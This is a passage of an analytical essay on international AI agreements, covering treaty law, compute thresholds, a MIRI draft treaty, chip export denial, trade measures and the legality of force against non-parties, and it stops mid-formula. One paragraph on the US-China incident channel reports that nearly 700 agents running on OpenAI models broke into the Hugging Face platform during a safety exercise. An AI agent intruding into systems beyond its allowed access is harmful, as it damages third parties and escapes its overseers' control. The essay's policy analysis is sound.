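# Membership, reservations and partial compliance in international agreements on AI development

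## How states become bound, and what an AI agreement would regulate

An international agreement on AI development would be a set of promises between governments about how the companies, laboratories and agencies under their authority may build and use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Proposals range from requiring accident reports to banning the training of any model above a certain size. As of December 2026, no binding agreement limits the training of frontier AI. The first treaty specifically on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

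Similar problems recur in international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer. Some states stay out, while others join on their own terms, keep only some of their promises, or leave. How these problems would affect an AI agreement depends on when a promise becomes legally binding on a state and which activity it covers.

### The steps of joining

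The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. How the United Kingdom joined it illustrates the steps in order. A United Nations conference in Vienna adopted the text on 22 May 1969, by 79 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions. Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not oblige any state to follow the treaty, even those that voted in favour.

Britain signed the Convention on 20 April 1970. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it commits a state to little. Under Article 18 of the Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its core aim, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, which Britain did on 25 June 1971 by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General.

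People also use "ratification" for the domestic approval that a government must obtain first, but this is a separate step. The United States signed the Convention four days after Britain. An American president may ratify such a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have agreed, and the Senate, which received the text in 1971, has never approved it. The United States is therefore still a Non-party, meaning a state that the treaty does not bind, whether because it never signed, signed without ratifying, or withdrew.

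The Convention still did not bind Britain when it ratified in 1971, because the treaty's entry-into-force condition had not been met. Such a condition sets the number or kind of states that must consent before a treaty binds anyone. The Convention required thirty-five states, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, thirty days after the thirty-fifth had consented. Britain then became a Party, a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, more than eight years after ratifying. China, which had never signed the Convention, joined in September 1997 by accession, which does in one step what signature and ratification do in two.

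States can agree to be bound by signature alone, which is faster than ratification. The memorandum that set up the crisis hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union entered into force the day their representatives signed it in June 1963. Two governments could conclude an AI agreement just as quickly. A treaty open to all states would be more likely to require ratification, because many governments would need new laws before they could control what private companies train.

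### Two rules from the Vienna Convention

Article 26 states the rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*: a treaty in force binds its Parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a Party may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. For example, if a government has promised that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size, and a company lawfully does so because parliament never passed the necessary act, the government has broken the treaty.

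Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any duties expressly and in writing. If the United States, China and a hundred other countries agreed to stop large training runs, a state outside the agreement could lawfully continue them, and a developer could try to move there. The Parties might restrict that state's trade or refuse to sell it chips, but they could not accuse it of breaching a treaty it had never joined.

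A treaty rule can, however, come to bind states outside the treaty as customary law if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Articles 26 and 34 are themselves customary law, so they apply to the United States even though it never ratified the Convention. States have no general practice of limiting AI training that could become customary law, so an agreement would have to rely on consent.

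### Treaties, declarations and pledges

The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a 1990 meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement. The court relied on the commitments in the text, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude an agreement.

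In a political declaration, governments state common aims without taking on legal duties. The declaration that the Chinese, Russian and American leaders issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 appears to be one. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reported that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Such a declaration needs no ratification and can be ready in days. A government that ignores it may lose trust or provoke retaliation, but other governments cannot claim that it breached a treaty.

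A company's pledge is even further from a treaty, because companies cannot become Parties to an agreement between states and can usually revise a voluntary promise unless a contract or national law makes it binding. Some texts have signatories from both governments and industry. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they gain access to markets. A government could give the pledge legal force by writing this condition into its own law, but only for firms that want to sell in its market.

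### What an agreement could regulate

Four objects of regulation recur in the proposals: the training of models, the chips that do the training, research on better methods, and the release and use of finished models. Of these, training has the most convenient unit of measurement. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For the common type of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

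training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations (FLOP).

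A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty with two thresholds. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.

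| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10^24 | The ban begins in the same draft |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as Scher and colleagues cite it |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released, from the same source |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
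| 4 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024), by Meta's own figure |
| 5 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), by an estimate of the research group Epoch AI |

The estimated training computation for Grok 4, among the largest published, is about 500 times the proposed ceiling. Several leading developers no longer disclose their figures, so the largest estimates are the least certain. The ceiling would also have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had it been in force at the time. The draft restricts only new training and allows existing models to stay in use.

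A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low ceiling for that reason. They also expect better methods and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained with the same amount today. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models over time unless the Parties can lower it. A count of training operations also omits the computation spent each time a model is used, which developers can increase to get better answers.

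Rules on chips make the limits on training computation enforceable. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Under the same draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and half that is an optimistic rate in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and the ceiling of 10^24 in about four years. A data centre with 10,000 would pass the ceiling in a little over two days. A small hidden cluster is therefore a slow way to cheat, but a large one could finish a forbidden run within days, so occasional inspections would be a poor check on it. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical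 access to the chips until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

Limits on research are meant to keep better algorithms from getting more capability out of the same computation, which a cap on computation alone would not prevent. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances frontier training or would help a state evade verification, and would check compliance through means including interviews and whistleblowers. Such a rule would be far harder to draft and enforce than a cap on computation, since much of the research takes place in people's heads and on ordinary computers.

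Rules on release and use, which do not regulate training, could require developers to test models before publishing them, require companies to report incidents, or forbid particular uses, such as in weapons. The diplomacy of late 2026 concerned this last group almost exclusively.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, agreed in September 2026 to continue discussing it. After Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for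 using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Those gaps could affect which incidents get reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice between these triggers would determine whether a break-in that does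 little damage gets reported.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

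In his speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Trump then promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* gives a longer version of the passage, in which he calls the technology almost entirely good, asks for great care with its bad sides, and rejects any measure meant to control and stifle it.

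Trump's meeting with Xi on 19 November settled little in writing. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, while Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, saw no major breakthrough. Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the November 2024 statement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear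 weapons. But it is one side's oral account, and none of these reports mentions a signed text or a way to verify compliance. Veja wrote on the day of the meeting that details of the incident channel were still to come.

Trump's rejection of regulation is only partial. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. At a press conference on 20 November he said the two countries could work on safeguards together, but added, in the version that Global Times took from CBS, "Whoever wins SI wins." He is most consistently opposed to a multilateral body. More than 20 leaders called for one under UN auspices in September, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that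 a White House official had by then already said Washington would press the members of the G20, the group of major economies, to set up no new AI oversight bodies. On this evidence, an understanding between two governments is easier to imagine than a treaty open to all.

The G20 leaders' summit is on 14 and 15 December in Doral, near Miami, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, and Trump and Xi are expected to meet there again. Little progress on AI is expected. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester accord" on AI from the summit Britain will host in November 2027. Politico's reporting, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests he will avoid any substantial move in Miami and start private talks instead.

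Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, drawing on a government statement, describes a British plan with four parts: people must be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to evaluate models, and governments should steer the technology towards beneficial uses and curb misuse. Burnham does not propose to stop development. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risk, and at a summit in Barbados he asked member states to begin discussing it.

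## States that stay outside

Governments stay out of treaties for different reasons, and a response that addresses one reason may do nothing about another. For example, paying for inspectors can persuade a poor state to join, but it will not persuade a state that fears its neighbour's missiles.

### Why governments refuse

Complying with an agreement costs states money and business. A cap on training would cost the United States revenue that its AI companies are counting on, and a small state would have to supervise an industry it hardly has. In a post about countries outside its proposed treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects smaller countries' main hesitation to be the expense of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies.

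A government may also stay out because it believes it needs what the treaty forbids. If a rival has the weapon, or could build it in secret, giving it up looks dangerous whatever the treaty offers in return. One state's refusal can then lead to another's. Egypt, for example, has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention because Israel has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Other governments object to the terms. Some treaties let a few states keep what everyone else must give up, and a state that would have to give it up may prefer no treaty to a permanent disadvantage.

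Finally, a government may agree with the treaty's aim and still leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Suppose that 100 identical states would each lose 10 units by complying, and that each state that complies brings every state, including those outside, a benefit of 1 unit. If all comply, each gains 100 and loses 10, for a net gain of 90. If one state stays out, it gains 99 and loses nothing. Every state has the same incentive to stay out, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

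This only partly describes AI. A country with no prospect of building a frontier model could free-ride, enjoying a lower risk while others paid for the inspections. A country capable of building one could not free-ride by developing superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, because it would lose the lower risk too. To go ahead, its government would have to doubt the danger or expect to control the result, and neither money nor inspectors would address those beliefs.

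### What Parties may lawfully do

Parties can use retorsion, but not countermeasures, against a state that merely stays outside a treaty. Retorsion is an act that harms another state's interests without violating any obligation towards it, such as ending aid, refusing visas or declining to sell a product. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, and a state may take one only in response to another state's breach. Staying outside a treaty is not a breach, because the treaty does not bind Non-parties.

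Trade law limits the measures that governments can take against Non-parties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ordinarily may not ban exports to another member, or refuse its goods while accepting the same goods from others. A government that stopped chip sales to Non-parties would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests, which covers measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether such an emergency existed. It is unsettled whether the risk from AI training would count as one.

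The UN Security Council can bind states that have not joined a treaty, because every UN member has agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. The resolution binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as much as it binds the treaty's parties. The Council could in principle extend a limit on AI training to every country in the same way. A resolution would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

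### The three nuclear holdouts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, divides its Parties into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

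India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to the treaty's separate classes for nuclear and non-nuclear states. It was also worried about China, with which it had fought a war in 1962, and which tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Pakistan has said it would not join unless India did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and treats them as a last safeguard against hostile neighbours.

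In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. Both had been provided on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. Supplier governments responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Under the group's original guidelines, a buyer had to accept safeguards only on the goods it bought, so it could run an imported reactor under inspection and make bombs in an uninspected plant. In 1992 the group began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, a condition that American law had imposed on American exports since 1978.

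The stricter rule hurt India but did not persuade it to join. Its power reactors ran short of uranium, and by 2008 they were producing at about half of capacity. But its weapons programme no longer depended on foreign suppliers, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998. Several other holdouts joined in the 1990s, including South Africa in 1991, France and China in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. France and China joined as recognised nuclear powers and gave up no weapons. South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal as apartheid and the country's conflict with its neighbours were ending, and Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and settled their rivalry. Pressure from suppliers may have helped, but it was hardly the main cause.

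President George W. Bush then decided that India was worth more as a partner. After a bilateral deal in 2005 and three years of lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus on 6 September 2008 to exempt India from the rule. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place under safeguards 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building. It also promised to give inspectors wider access through an Additional Protocol, to control its exports, and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

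India's exemption gave inspectors access to reactors they would not otherwise have seen, and imported uranium helped Indian power stations recover. India has not tested a weapon since, although it had already stopped in 1998. But India accepted no limit on its arsenal, eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, and every tonne of imported fuel freed a tonne of Indian uranium for military use. Other governments had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for the trade that India now obtained while keeping its own. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. China built more reactors there anyway, claiming that an old contract covered them. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

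A chip supplier would face the same choice that nuclear suppliers faced before 1992. It could require inspection only of the data centres that house its chips, or of every large data centre in the buyer's country. Under the weaker condition, a government could use the imported chips for permitted work, freeing its other chips for forbidden training. The waiver for India suggests that suppliers may drop even the stronger condition when the outsider is a large market and a useful ally.

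### Trade measures against Non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out CFCs and other gases that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that outsiders found costly to ignore. Under Article 4, Parties had to stop importing the listed gases from Non-parties from 1 January 1990. A revision agreed in London in 1990 also required them to stop exporting the gases to Non-parties from 1 January 1993. That year, Parties extended the import ban to products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans.

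Parties could exempt a non-member state that showed with data that it was meeting the protocol's limits. Because the restrictions depended on conduct as well as membership, they were easier to defend under trade law as environmental policy. No government ever brought a formal trade complaint against them.

The protocol had 30 Parties, counting the European Community, when it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It had about 60 by the middle of 1990, about 90 by late 1992 and 150 by the end of 1995, and in 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every UN member had joined. South Korea offers the best evidence that the trade restrictions in Article 4 contributed to this growth. It had been expanding its CFC production, but its economy depended on exporting manufactured goods to countries that were about to refuse those containing CFCs, and it joined in 1992. The economist Scott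 Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions reduced the incentive to free-ride, because each new Party closed another market to countries still outside.

Other developments besides the trade restrictions also encouraged states to join. During the same few years, scientists established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, chemical companies developed substitutes, and rich countries began to pay for the transition in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had promised money but before the export ban took effect. Nobody knows how many states would have joined without Article 4.

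The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, has a similar device. Its annex sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary commercial use:

| Chemicals | Trade with Non-parties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest precursors | Forbidden from April 1997 |
| Schedule 2: precursors with modest commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Forbidden from April 2000; until then the recipient state had to certify the end use |
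| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed if the recipient state certifies the end use |

The approaching restrictions influenced the United States. The American chemical industry lobbied for ratification and warned that, by its own estimate, it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate gave its consent five days before the treaty took effect. The Convention had 87 Parties at that point and about 130 when the ban on Schedule 2 trade began. It has 193 today.

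The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions have not brought in the states with strong security reasons to refuse. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt and North Korea have done neither. Syria stayed out for sixteen years and joined in September 2013 for reasons unrelated to trade, when the United States was threatening to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus.

Both treaties targeted goods that outsiders wanted, that Parties largely supplied, and that customs officers could recognise. AI chips fit this description well if the United States and its allies join the agreement, but AI models fit it badly, partly because anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. The ozone negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993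 because nobody could tell at a border how a board had been cleaned. Software written with the help of a forbidden model would present the same problem.

### Inducements

The London meeting that tightened the ozone protocol's trade rules also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if new countries, chiefly China and India, joined. Developing countries with low CFC consumption also received ten extra years to comply. These terms removed most of the reason to refuse for governments that objected mainly to the cost.

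Security guarantees can matter more than money. Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in December 1994. In return it got reactor fuel from Russia, American money for dismantling missiles, and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and any government that gives up a powerful technology in exchange for such assurances will now remember that.

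An inducement to join is weaker if outsiders can get it too. The IAEA gives technical aid to its member states whether or not they belong to the NPT, so India and Pakistan could receive it without giving anything up. Benefits can also give a state the means to do what the treaty is meant to prevent, as Canada's reactor did in India.

For AI, MIRI suggests offering new members time on the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical help and a share of the monitoring costs. Computing time is better to offer than hardware because the coalition can monitor how a member uses it and switch it off. The draft by Scher and colleagues reflects the same concern about losing control of hardware. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, since chips go out of date within a few years. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both the United States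 and China, who would weigh the risk that the buyer might build up an industry and then withdraw.

### Who has declined to sign AI declarations

No government has yet been asked to accept a binding limit on AI training. The closest evidence of which states would refuse one comes from non-binding declarations, which are much easier to sign.

| Text | Date | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
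| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, India and France | United States, Britain |
| Military AI declaration of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | United States, China |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers |
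| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission, at its launch | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China |

The United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but found that it was too vague on global governance and did not cover national security in enough depth.

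Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of conferences on the use of AI in war. The United States and China had both endorsed its first text in 2023. At the 2026 meeting, Reuters reported, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain free. Two weeks later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation said that it rejected global governance of AI altogether.

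The September 2026 call came closer to asking for control. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it in New York during the UN General Assembly. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its central demand, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

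The leaders hope for binding safety measures, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described their call as a demand for them, but their signatures bind nobody. Hindustan Times noted that the text neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that it doesn't propose a slowdown either. If Washington or Beijing had signed, they would have faced little more than an expectation that they would later take part in negotiations.

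That expectation may have been the obstacle for the United States. A year earlier, the Trump administration had rejected a legally binding global oversight body in favour of "voluntary frameworks" (Fast Company, 2025). China's motives are less clear, since it has signed other multilateral texts on AI and promotes an international AI organisation of its own.

India's absence recalls its objection to the NPT. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) says India has long opposed any form of governance that would freeze the gap in capability between countries. The call's signatories tried to meet that concern by asking for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions. The article argues that India preferred to keep its options open, and that it should now use its position between the United States and China to help define an "incident" and a "capability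 threshold" before those two countries settle the definitions between themselves.

By the next day, one more country had joined the call, bringing the total to 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). President Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November and spoke of 18 heads of state and government, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Of these, only France had not already endorsed the September call. Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

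All 193 UN member states, including the United States and China, attended the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Brookings reported. Attendance did not commit them to anything. So far the two leading powers have been willing to talk and to sign texts without specific obligations, but have stayed out of those that point towards outside supervision.

### Denying chips to outsiders

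The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that the United States and China have changed their minds and lead the agreement together. Under Article I, only Parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could contribute to a superintelligence if left unsupervised. The Parties would enforce this rule on outsiders by controlling what they sell to them.

Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to Non-parties. Selling them other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, would also need authorisation. These include many of the processors in phones and cars, so the coalition could put pressure on a country's whole economy and not only its AI companies, much as the ozone protocol threatened South Korea's exports.

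A Non-party could still rent chips remotely in the facilities monitored under Articles V and VII, but only for permitted purposes. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off this remote access too if necessary, along with access to finished models. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from outside the agreement, so that companies there could not undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. Under its proposal, Parties would also forbid their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere.

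Denying chips to a country would work best if it had no chip industry of its own. MIRI notes that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the best chips, that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all the processors, and that three companies dominate the specialised memory. An outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Denial would work less well if China stayed outside, because it already makes some AI chips and is trying to reproduce the rest of the supply chain. MIRI also concedes that years of research in a Non-party could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

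Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it cannot join most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest modelling a solution on the arrangement for its nuclear plants, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI agreement would need some such solution, because Taiwan makes most of the chips that the Parties would be trying to track.

Article X also encourages Parties to look for dangerous AI work in Non-parties but does not oblige them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because any government that accepts the danger already has reason to look. That may be true of the United States and China, but a smaller Party could reasonably free-ride by leaving the expense to them.

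The draft gives reluctant governments new grounds to object to unequal terms. Its Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China. Together they can amend the treaty for all Parties, and an inspector from either country could veto any other Party's training run above 10^22 FLOP. The NPT lets the privileged states keep their weapons but not rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and allows quick decisions, and they allow for the Council to grow. India, or a European country with an AI industry, might well prefer to stay outside and bargain.

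### Force against outsiders

If denial fails, Article XII permits "Protective Actions". Any Party may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, on "credible evidence" that the target is working towards a superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the Party must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the project. The Party would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the case afterwards. Other Parties promise not to retaliate.

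Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, with two relevant exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may require a state to act before an attack.

Many lawyers accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation. Some governments read imminence more loosely and would allow a strike at the last moment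 when it could still succeed.

A training run fits neither version easily. The developer is not planning an attack, and in the scenario that most worries Scher and colleagues, the harm would be accidental. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This presumption would cover a Non-party that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about four times the ceiling. Because the ceiling is deliberately low, a strike on such a run would be hard to call necessary or proportionate.

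The Security Council has rejected a similar argument before. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, saying Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. In Resolution 487 the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The reactor was a more familiar danger than a data centre, and Iraq's government was openly hostile to Israel.

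Putting the right into a treaty would not solve the problem. The draft refers to Non-parties acting "in violation of" its articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also places members' duties under the Charter above their duties under any other agreement. The promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression would therefore bind only the states that made it. The country under attack would keep its right of self-defence, and its allies outside the treaty could lawfully help it. The Council's review would also offer little protection because the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

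Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a danger this large whether or not a treaty says they will. As examples of such action, they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They think it is better for the treaty to say so, because a government that knows the consequences is less likely to start a forbidden project, and because a written rule can include limits and a review.

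Scher and colleagues' point about deterrence is reasonable, but the precedents show only what powerful states have done, which may not be legal. They also involve Iraq and Iran, which were both Parties to the NPT. No coalition bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for staying out, and India eventually received a waiver. North Korea, which left the NPT, built its weapons despite heavy sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

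A coalition that wanted a lawful basis for force against an outsider would do better to seek a Security Council resolution declaring the outsider's project a threat to peace. With the United States and China leading the agreement, neither would veto the resolution. The coalition would still have to persuade the other three members with vetoes, Russia, France and Britain, possibly within the few days that a large data centre needs to finish a forbidden run.

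## How many states must join, and which ones

Economists who study pollution treaties usually assume that each state's restraint reduces the harm a little, whatever the others do, so a treaty can still be useful when many states stay out. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a single developer could cause a catastrophe. If so, an agreement may fail because one capable state refuses to join.

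### When each state's restraint helps a little

In the free-riding example above, the other states did not react when one stayed out. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements whose members can react. No outside authority can make sovereign states cooperate, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

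The simplest version of the theory has N equal states, each of which first decides whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does whatever is best for itself. A state that restrains itself pays a cost c, and its restraint gives a benefit b to every state, including itself. If k members restrain themselves:

gain per member = k × b − c

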